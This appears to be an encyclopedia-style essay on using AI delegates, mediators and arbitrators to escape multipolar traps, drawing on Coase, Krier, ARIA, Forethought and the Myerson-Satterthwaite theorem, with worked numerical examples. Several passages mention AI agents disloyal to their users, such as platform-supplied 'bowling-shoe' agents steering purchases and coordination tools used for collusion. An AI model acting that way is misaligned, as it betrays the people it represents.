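# AI-enabled bargaining, contracting and arbitration as coordination technology

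## Multipolar traps, transaction costs and the Coase theorem

AI-enabled bargaining, contracting and arbitration is a group of proposals for using AI systems to help people, firms and governments reach agreements and keep them. The software would look for deals that its users have missed, negotiate terms, check whether each side performs, and settle disputes for much less than lawyers and courts charge. The proposals rest on two older ideas. One, from game theory, explains why competitors can reach an outcome that none of them wanted. The other is an economic argument from 1960 about what people would agree to if making agreements cost nothing.

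### Multipolar traps

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by sacrificing something they all value, so all end up worse off than if none had done so. The best-known account, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), gives fourteen examples, including arms races, sweatshops and election campaign funding. In one, a garment manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, and his rivals might too, but whoever raises wages first also has to raise prices and loses business to those who didn't.

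A small invented case shows the structure. Two firms share a market worth 24 million dollars a year, and each spends 2 million on safety. A firm that cuts this spending saves the 2 million and also gets its products out sooner, which takes 5 million of sales from the other firm. The accidents that follow cost *both* firms 4 million each, since customers blame the whole industry. Yearly profits, in millions, then look like this:

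| | Firm B keeps its safety spending | Firm B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its safety spending** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 1, B earns 13 |
| **Firm A cuts it** | A earns 13, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps spending, A earns 13 million by cutting and 10 million by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns 4 million by cutting and 1 million by not cutting. So A earns 3 million more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut, and each earns 4 million when each could have earned 10 million if neither had cut. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Each cut gains 3 million for the firm that makes it and loses the other firm 9 million, but neither firm has any reason to take the other's loss into account.

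A firm that keeps up its safety spending while its rival cuts earns 1 to the rival's 13, and sooner or later it will shrink, sell out or lose its investors. Over time only the firms that cut are left, even if every founder cared about safety at the start. Alexander illustrates this with rats on an island. Some of them make art until food runs short. Then the rats that give up art to forage leave slightly more survivors in each generation, until no artists remain. The same would happen to any value that puts those who keep it at a disadvantage, unless all the competitors can agree to keep it.

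The world still contains art and a fair amount of safety spending, and Alexander names four things that have held the traps back: spare resources, physical limits on how far competition can go, the need of firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, a forecast he supports more with illustrations than with data. Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds him too pessimistic and suggests that the outlook changes a good deal if people are 95% selfish rather than 100%.

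Repetition also helps. Suppose the two firms meet every year, and each keeps spending until the other cuts, then cuts permanently. A firm that cuts now gains 3 million this year and loses 6 million in every later year. If *d* is what a dollar next year is worth to the firm today, cutting is profitable only when 3 is greater than 6*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, when *d* is below one third. Few firms are that impatient. But this result depends on each firm noticing the other's cut promptly and on there being a next year, and a race whose winner takes the market permanently is much closer to a single round.

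### Transaction costs

An agreement to keep spending would be worth 6 million a year to each of the two firms, so it is natural to ask why they don't simply make one. Part of the answer is that agreements cost something. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a counterparty, agreeing terms, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement. The classic treatment is by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, an article about factories, ranchers and other neighbours who get in each other's way. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, reprinted the article with replies to its critics, and adopted a three-way split of these costs from another economist, Carl Dahlman. Applied to the two firms, it comes out roughly as follows:

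- **Search and information.** Each firm has to learn who its rivals are, what they spend on safety, and whether they might be open to a deal.
- **Bargaining and decision.** They have to settle what counts as safety spending, how much of it is enough, and whether one side should pay the other something. Each firm's own board then has to approve the result.
- **Policing and enforcement.** Somebody has to inspect the accounts, and somebody has to do something about a firm that cheats.

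People will make a deal only when the gain from it exceeds the sum of these costs. When the costs are too high, Coase saw three alternatives. The parties can merge into one firm, so that a manager's decision replaces the bargain. A government can issue a rule. Or everyone can put up with the harm, which is sometimes cheapest, since managers and regulators also cost money and regulators make mistakes. In Alexander's starker version, a central authority can end a trap by decree, but everyone then has to live under that authority, which may become a tyrant.

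Lower transaction costs would be a way to escape the traps without giving anyone that much power. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier divides these costs almost exactly as Dahlman did and argues that AI agents could reduce all of them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

### The Coase theorem

According to the Coase theorem, parties with clear rights and no transaction costs will bargain to an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. "Efficient" here means that total gains minus total losses, across everyone, are as large as possible.

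Suppose a factory gains 60 by polluting and its neighbour loses 100 from the smoke. No filter is available, so the factory either runs or stops. Running it causes a net loss of 40, so stopping is efficient.

Suppose first that the neighbour has a legal right to clean air. The factory would pay at most 60 for permission to pollute, and the neighbour would want at least 100 to give it. No price suits both, so they make no deal and the factory stops polluting.

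Now suppose the factory has a legal right to pollute. The neighbour would pay anything up to 100 to be rid of the smoke, and the factory would take anything over 60. They might settle on 80, and again the factory stops.

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept before preferring no deal. When the factory holds the right, its reservation value is to receive 60, and the neighbour's is to pay 100. The surplus is the parties' total gain from an agreement compared with having none, here 100 minus 60, or 40. The price of 80 splits the surplus evenly, but any price between 60 and 100 would also stop the smoke.

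| Who holds the right | What they agree | Does the factory run? | Factory's result | Neighbour's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Nothing | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | Neighbour pays 80 | No | 80 | −80 | 0 |
| Factory, and bargaining is impossible | Nothing | Yes | 60 | −100 | −40 |

The law makes no difference to the smoke because turning down a payment costs as much as making one. Coase showed this with a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer would offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns enough to cover the $3 along with his other costs. Bargaining doesn't always stop the harm. Had the factory gained 120 from polluting,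 it would have run under both legal rules, and under one of them it would have paid the neighbour.

Coase was deliberately even-handed because he thought economists had gone wrong by asking only how to restrain whoever causes the harm. One of his cases, *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), concerned a London confectioner who had used one of his two noisy mortars in the same place for more than sixty years. A doctor then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, found he could not listen to his patients' chests, and won a court order to stop the machinery. The nuisance depended on both the mortars and the consulting room. If bargaining had involved no transaction costs, the confectioner could have bought back the right to make noise whenever it was worth more to him than quiet was to the doctor. In *The Swedes Get It Right*, Friedman concludes from this line of reasoning that the real problem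 was transaction costs rather than the spillover of harm as such.

Suppose the factory holds the right to pollute, and the lawyers, meetings and inspections needed for a deal cost 45. The deal would create only 40, so nobody makes it and the smoke continues. If the neighbour holds the right instead, the factory stops polluting without a deal, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the law gives the right to. If the cost of a deal falls from 45 to 5, the parties will make it even when the factory holds the right, and they will have 35 left to share. Nearly everything that advocates hope for from AI in this area is a version of this reduction in the cost of making a deal.

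Paul Samuelson challenged the theorem on its own terms. He pointed out that two people who both stand to gain from a deal may still fail to make it because they cannot agree on how to divide the gain. In the example, they might quarrel over whether the price should be 65 or 95 until one of them walks away. Coase granted that this could happen even with unlimited time to talk, but he expected it to be rare. People buy and sell land, machinery and labour every day even though the price is indeterminate in the same way, and those who can never agree on a price end up with no income.

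Coase's reassurance seems right for ordinary markets, where, as he noted, substitutes keep the range of possible prices narrow. It is weakest in the cases that matter most here, because the neighbour has no second factory to approach and a firm caught in a safety race cannot choose a different rival. It weakens further when the parties hide their reservation values from each other.

The other dispute is about wealth. The legal rule settles who pays whom. In the table the neighbour is 80 worse off when the factory holds the right, and Krier accordingly treats the starting allocation of rights as a constitutional choice. He adds that it can change the outcome as well as the bill, since a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash. Suppose the neighbour has only 50 in the bank and cannot borrow. She would refuse 99 to put up with the smoke, yet she can't raise the 60 it would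 take to stop it, so the factory's right to pollute now decides the matter. Coase considered such effects too small to bother with in most cases, and for a confectioner and a doctor in Victorian London he was probably correct. Where the harm is large compared with what the victim owns, I<br>

t is much harder to set them aside.

Coase assumed zero transaction costs to simplify the first half of his argument, and in the second half he called this "a very unrealistic assumption". The name "Coase theorem" came from the economist George Stigler, who compared a world without transaction costs to a physical world without friction. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) traces how an illustrative argument grew from there into a centrepiece of law and economics. This frustrated Coase, who had wanted economists to study transaction costs instead of a world without them.

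### Finding a deal, getting everyone to join it, and making it stick

AI systems could take several roles in a negotiation. An AI delegate negotiates for one principal (the person or organisation it represents) and should serve that principal's interests. An AI mediator serves all the parties by proposing terms, but cannot impose them. An AI arbitrator decides a dispute, or drafts the decision, when the parties have agreed in advance to accept the ruling.

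How much each of them can help depends on which part of the problem is blocking an agreement. *Finding a deal* means discovering terms that every party prefers to no deal. For the factory and its neighbour, that is a price between 60 and 100. Delegates and mediators work mainly on this part, and cheap computation plausibly helps with it.

*Getting everyone to join* becomes difficult as the number of parties grows. Suppose the one neighbour is now a hundred households that lose 1 each. If the factory has the right to pollute, the households must raise more than 60 between them, and each would like the others to pay. A free rider is a party that stays out of an agreement and enjoys its benefits without paying. If instead every household has a right to clean air and the factory would gain 150 by running, the factory needs all hundred to sign, and the last household can demand most of the surplus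 of 50. A holdout is a party that withholds consent the deal requires in order to get a larger share. Explaining the terms better won't change what free riders or holdouts do, because they already understand them.

*Making it stick* means getting the parties to keep the agreement after they sign it. The Alignment Forum's entry on Moloch gives the example of scientists who waste time competing for grants. If they all promised to cap the hours they spend on applications, each would still have an incentive to break the promise. Likewise, once the two firms have agreed to keep up their safety spending, each still earns 3 million more by cutting it. Suppose each firm deposits 4 million with a third party and forfeits it by cutting. A firm that cuts then ends up with 9 million instead of 10 million if the other keeps the agreement, and with nothing instead of 1 million if the other cuts too, so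 keeping the agreement is the better choice either way. This works only if someone can detect a cut and the firm that made it cannot get its deposit back. Krier is optimistic about AI agents, but he still wants courts to handle cases where a company's agent agrees to a fee and the company refuses to pay.

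## The proposals and the argument behind them

Krier describes most fully how AI bargaining might work in daily life. Everyone would have a personal AI delegate with detailed information about their preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. These delegates would bargain constantly, often over sums too small for a person to bother with.

### The delivery truck and the developer

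In Krier's main example, a resident has a child with asthma, and her agent posts a high price for diesel vehicles entering the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route, then either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents along the way drop their prices to zero.

Krier gives no figures, so suppose forty households live on the street. Thirty-nine ask for 2p each and the family with the asthmatic child asks for 60p, for a total of £1.38. On a normal day the detour costs the truck's operator £1.20, so the truck goes round. When roadworks raise the cost of the detour to £4, the operator pays the £1.38 and the truck drives through. If the prices match the real harm, both outcomes are efficient. During the roadworks, a ban would have made the operator spend £4 to spare the residents £1.38 of harm.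 With no rule, the truck would have driven through on the normal day, causing £1.38 of harm to save the operator £1.20. That wastes only 18p, which is too little to justify a meeting, so councils choose between a ban and no rule.

In another example, a developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential area, and the developer's agent has to find a price that every homeowner would accept. Say fifty homeowners would each want £10,000, and the site is worth £800,000 more to the developer than the next best one. The developer pays them £500,000 or somewhat more in total and builds. If they each wanted £20,000, the total would be £1 million and the developer would build elsewhere. Today a planning authority decides, and Krier thinks the result depends on who has more influence over the authority. One stubborn owner could still block the deal, so he suggests a bargaining club that makes a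 single joint offer, and a tax on the price each owner claims.

Krier would have the agents settle some questions by equal vote rather than by payment, whatever their principals' wealth. He names neighbourhood character as one of these questions, although the developer in his example pays cash for it.

### Forethought, ARIA and the economists

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines tools that the research organisation Forethought thinks people could soon build with AI. Automated negotiation would give each party a delegate and add a neutral mediator, which could search for deals using information the parties wouldn't show each other. "Arbitrarily easy arbitration" would settle disputes quickly and cheaply. A designer who can't afford to sue over an unpaid £2,000 invoice may turn down a client she doesn't know, but she could take the job if a ruling cost £5. Confidential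 monitoring would let a trusted system check whether a party had kept an agreement without revealing that party's secrets.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a similar idea. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, proposes infrastructure that would let agents make contracts with each other "without intermediaries". Cryptography and secure hardware would replace some of the trust that people now place in lawyers and platforms. For instance, a borrower could show a lender her financial history and later receive proof that the lender had deleted it.

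ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem from whether agents are clever enough or faithful to their users, and hopes to make progress on it even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Its programme has nearly £50 million. In early 2027, ARIA plans to open a test site where agents will run small businesses while rival teams earn rewards for finding their security weaknesses.

Economists have also taken up the idea. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a book chapter due out in 2026, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues examine how AI agents would affect markets. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues write in 2025 slides that "many transaction costs are labor costs", and AI may do that labour very cheaply. Agents also don't need to hurry. One could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027, and run many such negotiations at once.

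These proposals were not developed independently, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ARIA takes its delivery truck example from Krier and cites Shahidi and colleagues, and Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay.

### Six premises

None of these authors lays out the whole case for escaping multipolar traps as a formal argument, but their reasoning combines into one with six premises:

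1. Traps persist because agreements are costly.
2. AI will make agreements cheap.
3. The parties will keep the deals that AI helps them find.
4. Enough of the parties that matter will join.
5. The tools will serve the parties and not the tools' owners.
6. Coalitions that help other people will gain more from cheap coordination than coalitions that harm them.

Cutting the cost of leases and supply contracts would be worthwhile even if AI did nothing more, but the claim about traps depends on all six.

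Krier relies on all of them. He thinks society falls back on central rules because of transaction costs, and that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in future. He relies on reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have performed, to enforce deals, with courts as a backup. He expects ten thousand residents to be able to form a coalition against a factory instantly, and competition between providers to drive out agents that don't serve their users. He gives the least support for his claim that good coalitions will prevail. He argues that lower transaction costs help scattered people organise against concentrated wealth, and he relies on the law to deal with criminals.

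Forethought relies most on the first and last premises. It expects competitive pressure to push AI developers into a race unless they get better at coordinating, and it supports building these tools because it judges that the good uses of some of them outweigh the bad. ARIA relies more on agreements being easy to make and on technical ways to enforce them. It hopes to keep the tools loyal by removing the platform that would otherwise sit between two agents and set the rules and fees.

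Shahidi and colleagues make few firm predictions beyond falling transaction costs. They treat an agent's loyalty as an open problem, particularly when a platform supplies the agent. They warn that these "bowling-shoe" agents, as they call them, may steer users towards whatever the platform prefers to sell. They also note that many economists expected easy online search to eliminate price differences between sellers, which mostly didn't happen.

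In early evidence from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiated their own contracts in a bargaining task and did poorly in asymmetric settings. This limitation matters because rivals outside a laboratory are seldom in identical positions.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) challenges the idea that traps persist because agreement is hard to reach. It models firms that replace workers with AI. The displaced workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the sector, so each firm bears only a fraction of the damage it does.

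The size of the effect follows from their illustrative values. A task costs 100 in wages or 30 with AI, so automating it saves 70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the 70 she doesn't recover on the sector's goods, so the sector loses 35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates bears only 3.5 of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, and the firm continues until adapting the next one would cost 66.5. The ten firms would earn most if they all stopped when that cost reached 35, so they automate almost twice as much as is good for them.

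Everyone in the model can foresee this, but they are in the same position as the two firms that cut their safety spending. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even when no outside authority can compel it to. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement between the firms would be self-enforcing, and that only a tax on automation, of the policies they examine, reaches the best outcome for the firms.

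However, the firms in the model choose only once, and no court or deposit holds them to their promises. An enforceable contract might change the result. The model therefore counts more against the assumption that firms will keep their deals than against the transaction-cost explanation, at least if transaction costs include enforcement, as they did for Coase.

### What the authors concede

Krier would keep the state as enforcer. It would run the courts, define property and decide what agents may never agree to. He accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen, and he would not put a price on any discovery that let a single actor threaten civilisation. He would have the state prohibit such things.

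Krier also discusses a problem he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can promise not to seize other people's gains and then seize them anyway, because no court can force the ruler to keep the promise. Krier answers that publicly recorded agreements make the seizure more visible and so more politically damaging. That might restrain a government that fears its voters, but it probably wouldn't restrain one that doesn't.

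Forethought wants coordination tools for races between AI developers, a case close to the one Krier leaves to the state. Such a race could endanger everybody, but the developers are ordinary firms that can sign contracts. Krier's method would require them to buy consent from everyone exposed to the danger, which he doesn't propose. Forethought's tools would instead help the developers agree among themselves to be more careful. Forethought still calls generic acceleration of the technology "somewhat fraught", since companies could use the same tools to collude and a small group could use them to plan a coup. It favours carefully chosen projects and acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet.

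### Starting rights and wealth

As with the factory and its neighbour, the truck's operator pays the residents only because they hold the right to clean air. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and leave changes to them to democratic politics, though he describes that politics as slow, captured and dysfunctional.

His own examples show how hard it is to leave the rights unchanged. He would make any coalition that vetoes a building compensate the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants facing higher rents. But this rule weakens a homeowner's right to refuse before the bargaining starts, because she would have to pay to use it.

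Wealth also affects where the truck goes. Imagine two streets, each with an asthmatic child. The rich family wants £3 to put up with the fumes, and the poor family, which needs the cash, will take 30p. The truck will use the poor family's street. Krier observes that a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and he attributes this to the cost of organising poor residents. If organising were free, the favela's residents could set a price, but it would probably still be lower than the price in the Hamptons.

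Who holds the right at the start can affect the outcome even when nobody is short of money. People demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. Suppose a household would pay at most £50 a year for quiet evenings, but would want £120 a year to give them up if it already had them. A bar gains £80 a year from playing music outdoors. If the bar has the right to make noise, the music plays, because the household won't pay enough to make up for the bar's lost £80. If the household has a right to quiet, it would want £120 to allow the music, which is more than the music is worth to the bar, so the bar doesn't play it.

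Krier accepts this and leaves open whether agents should correct for such quirks or respect them. Correcting them would not always serve the principal, who would probably be angry if an agent valued the quiet at £50 and sold it for £65.

Krier proposes vouchers to address inequality. Governments or philanthropists would pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as the state pays for public defenders, with generous credits for matters such as healthcare decisions and none for parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could receive a basic allowance of computing credits to spend as they liked. Vouchers would get the poor family an agent, but they would not change the 30p it is willing to accept. Giving the family money or putting the route to an equal vote would do more.

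A basic agent might also lose to a better one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents negotiate consumer purchases with each other, and found that users with less capable agents faced significant losses against stronger ones. Krier expects agents to become cheap enough for this not to matter, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because phones don't bargain against each other. When two agents divide a surplus, an agent's skill relative to the other side matters more than its absolute skill. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could cost more for higher-stakes deals if extra computing power improves results, but they also expect the benefit of more computing to level off. Vouchers look much more adequate if that benefit levels off early.

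### Frictions that carry information

A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, makes a different objection, that some transaction costs are useful because the effort of overcoming them reveals what a person wants or can do.

Job applications are the example economists have studied most closely. If AI writes a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, each applicant has a reason to send many more. Employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person, which Shahidi and colleagues call congestion. Each applicant ignores the burden her letters put on everyone else, so cheaper communication can itself create a small coordination problem.

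*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what employers lost when language models spread on Freelancer.com, a site where they hire people for one-off coding jobs. Before then, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped an applicant as much as lowering her bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and applicants who did it were more likely to complete the work. After language models spread, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish the job.

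Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing proposals.

Employers can look for other signals. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of an AI cover-letter tool on the same site. The correlation between cover-letter tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. Work histories seem to be a partial substitute at best, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that applicants' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability,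 and newcomers have no history to show.

Another response is to make mass posting and applying harder again. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posts or to verify that a human wrote them. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for access. A small fee would discourage people from applying for hundreds of jobs at once. But paying it would show only that an applicant was interested, whereas a well-tailored letter was also evidence of her ability.

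Some people enjoy the friction itself. Horton and colleagues mention Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes as a counterpoint to their own argument. Agents could leave such errands to people without much loss.

The loss of information is harder to avoid in disputes over streets and buildings. A resident who spends three evenings at planning meetings shows that she cares about the outcome. If her agent can object to every project without any effort from her, an objection reveals almost nothing, and the developer can't tell whether a family would suffer badly or only wants money. Krier's tax on claimed prices would help, because it makes a large claim expensive to maintain.

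## AI mediators and private information

The developer can't tell whether a family would suffer badly or only wants money, and most negotiations have a similar problem. Each side knows its own reservation value and has a reason to hide it. The factory in the earlier example would stop polluting for anything over 60, but if it admits this, the neighbour will offer 61. So the factory claims to need 90, the neighbour claims she can't go above 70, and they may give up on a deal that would have suited both.

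A mediator can partly overcome the problem of private information by listening to each side in confidence. It looks for terms both would accept and reveals only those, or reveals that it found none. Human mediators already do this. An AI mediator could read much more about each side's position and try many more combinations of terms, and its operator could afterwards delete everything it had heard.

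### "We will pause if you would"

Suppose two AI developers would each stop training larger models for six months if the other did too. Neither wants to say so first, because an open offer would reveal its willingness to slow down, and the rival might carry on anyway. Each firm can instead give the mediator a private offer to pause if the other would. Since each offer depends on the other, the mediator checks whether both firms have made one. If they have, it announces the pause. Otherwise, it announces that there is no deal.

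When the terms are fixed in advance like this, neither firm gains by hiding what it wants. A firm that wants the joint pause risks nothing by saying yes, because its yes has no effect unless the other firm says yes too. A firm that doesn't want the pause can prevent it by saying no.

The secrecy is incomplete. If only two firms take part and no deal results, a firm that said yes knows the other said no. With three or more firms, it knows only that at least one other refused. A firm could also discover its rival's limit by proposing three months today, six tomorrow and nine the day after, so the mediator has to restrict how often firms can make proposals.

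A private offer is also of little use if nobody can enforce the pause. As with the two firms' safety spending, each developer may gain by breaking its word. A developer that planned to cheat would agree as readily as an honest one, and the honest one would then pause alone.

Fixed terms also don't adjust to differences between developers. One developer may be ahead and have more to lose from a pause, but it might still agree if the other paid it or accepted a tighter limit in return. To find such terms, the mediator has to know how much each developer cares about each term, so developers can gain by exaggerating.

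### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal in this situation. Their model has a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Leaving competition law aside, the object here can be the leading developer's pause, which would cost the leader *c* and be worth *v* to its rival. Each firm knows its own figure but only the probabilities of the other's possible figures. The two figures are independent and their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worth making.

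A mechanism is a rule that turns the two firms' reports into an outcome. Let *p*(*c*, *v*) be the chance that the deal goes ahead and *x*(*c*, *v*) the payment from buyer to seller. Averaged over the seller's possible costs, a buyer who reports *v* gets the deal with probability *P*(*v*) and pays *X*(*v*). An ideal mechanism would meet four conditions:

1. Honesty is each side's best policy if the other side is honest. For the buyer, *v*·*P*(*v*) − *X*(*v*) ≥ *v*·*P*(*w*) − *X*(*w*) for every false report *w*. A matching inequality holds for the seller.
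2. Nobody expects to lose by taking part. For the buyer, *v*·*P*(*v*) − *X*(*v*) ≥ 0 whatever *v* is, and again the seller has a matching condition.
3. The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
4. The deal goes ahead whenever it is worth making and never otherwise, so *p* = 1 if *v* > *c* and *p* = 0 if *v* < *c*.

According to the theorem, no mechanism meets all four. To satisfy the other three, an outsider would have to contribute on average at least

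*K* = ∫ *F*(*t*)·(1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that the seller's cost is below *t* and *G*(*t*) is the chance that the buyer's value is below *t*. The integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost, and *K* is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

The shortfall arises because a mechanism has to reward people for being honest. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for £100 million. If every worthwhile deal goes ahead, a buyer who values the pause at 0.70 gets it whenever it costs less than that, which is 70% of the time. A buyer who values it at 0.71 could claim 0.70, get the same deals at the same prices, and value each one 0.01 more. To keep her honest, the mechanism has to leave her about 0.007 (70% of 0.01) better off on average than the buyer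 who values it at 0.70.

Adding up these small steps from zero gives a buyer with value *v* an expected gain of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller an average of 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but the deals create only 1/6 on average, counting negotiations that rightly fail as zero. The shortfall of 1/6 is *K*.

### Why a perfect AI mediator faces the same limit

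An AI mediator could run thousands of rounds of talks and ask much shrewder questions than a form with space for a single number. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof also covers these procedures, through the revelation principle.

A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining procedure in which each side follows the strategy that serves it best given the other's. The mediator asks both sides for their true numbers, works out what each would have done in the original procedure, and imposes the same result. A firm that could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if its number were different. But it was already using its best strategy there, so it can't gain by lying. No mediator that gets honest answers in this way can meet all four conditions, so no bargaining procedure can either.

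The theorem assumes a mediator that costs nothing and computes perfectly. Better AI can therefore bring real negotiations closer to the theorem's limit, but it can't raise it as long as the parties act strategically and the mediator knows only what they choose to report.

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, examined how hidden information affects Coase's argument. He thought the Coase theorem was important only if efficient negotiation is likely, and noted that some economists regard it as the tautology that people who negotiate efficiently reach efficient outcomes. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, treat hidden information as a source of transaction costs. If we count it this way, the first of the six premises, that traps persist because agreements have high transaction costs, can still hold. The second premise, that AI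 will make those costs low, becomes harder to defend, because the costs from hidden information remain even when communication takes no effort.

### How much hidden information costs

In the example with numbers between 0 and 1, the best mechanism without a subsidy makes a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides submit a sealed price, and they trade at the average of the two only if the buyer's price is higher.

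Each side shades its price. In the equilibrium that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, the buyer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12 and the seller asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4. If the pause is worth *v* = 0.80 to the buyer and costs the seller *c* = 0.50, the buyer offers about 0.62, the seller asks for about 0.58, and they settle on 0.60. If the pause is worth only 0.70 to the buyer, the buyer offers 0.55, which is below the seller's price, and they miss a deal that would have created a total gain of 0.20.

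When the gap *d* = *v* − *c* is positive, its probability density is 1 − *d*, so the gains from all worthwhile deals average ∫*d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, about 84% of the total. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides and maximises its own profit would allow a deal only when the gap is at least 1/2, so the result for that broker comes from starting the integral at 1/2. The table also includes a yes-or-no offer at a fixed price of 1/2, which works like the private conditional offer.

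| Procedure | When the deal goes ahead | Worthwhile deals made | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows both numbers | *v* > *c* | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best mechanism without a subsidy | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Yes-or-no offer at a price of 1/2 | *c* ≤ 1/2 ≤ *v* | 50% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* ≥ *c* + 1/2 | 25% | 1/12 | 50% |

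The best mechanism misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but still captures 84% of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the ones that would have created the least value. If a pause would prevent a disaster, it is probably worth far more than what the parties would give up for it, so hidden information is less likely to prevent an agreement.

The example also leaves little for AI to do, since a clerk with two envelopes can reach the limit. A mediator's ability to search is more useful when the parties haven't yet worked out what to trade, for example a longer pause in exchange for access to safety research. Theory offers less guidance in such cases. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) analyse two parties negotiating over two assets. They call this a minimal departure from the classical models, but each party already has three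 private numbers instead of one.

### Ways round the limit

AI can't supply the missing 1/6, but an outsider could. Segal and Whinston show that in the two-party case the subsidy needed equals the whole expected gain from bargaining, and they note that a benevolent mediator willing to pay it is usually unavailable. In the example, the outsider would spend about 0.167 per negotiation to add about 0.026 to the gains, and the rest would enrich the two parties. A government might still think the subsidy worth paying for a pause in a dangerous race, because the public would benefit too.

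Having many buyers and sellers helps more. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, recounts Farrell's argument that hidden information can make free bargaining fail and that government might have to step in. Maskin replied that the cause was monopoly power. In his example, an apple grower pays a beekeeper to keep more bees because they pollinate his trees. If the grower can deal with only one beekeeper, he offers less than the bees are worth to him and may lose the deal. With many growers and beekeepers, a common price emerges, and nobody can move it much by bidding low or asking high.

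A market doesn't need many traders to capture most of the possible gains. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites a calculation that six traders on each side capture 99.31% of them when values are uniform, as in the example above. AI agents could plausibly create such markets for delivery routes or parking spaces by finding counterparties who would otherwise never have met. But they can't create a second leading AI developer for the rival to bargain with. Maskin also assumed that beekeepers can keep their bees away from growers who don't pay. If they couldn't, growers would rather stay out of the agreement and free ride.

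Cramton and colleagues found that changing who owns the object at the start can also solve the problem. A sole owner knows she can only sell, so she has a reason to overstate her value. Someone who owns half doesn't know whether she will buy the other half or sell her own. If she overstates her value, she may have to buy at too high a price, and if she understates it, she may have to sell at too low a price. With two owners whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, full efficiency is possible without a subsidy as long as neither owns more than about 79%. With equal shares, even the partner who benefits least, whose value is 0.5, can expect to gain 1/24.

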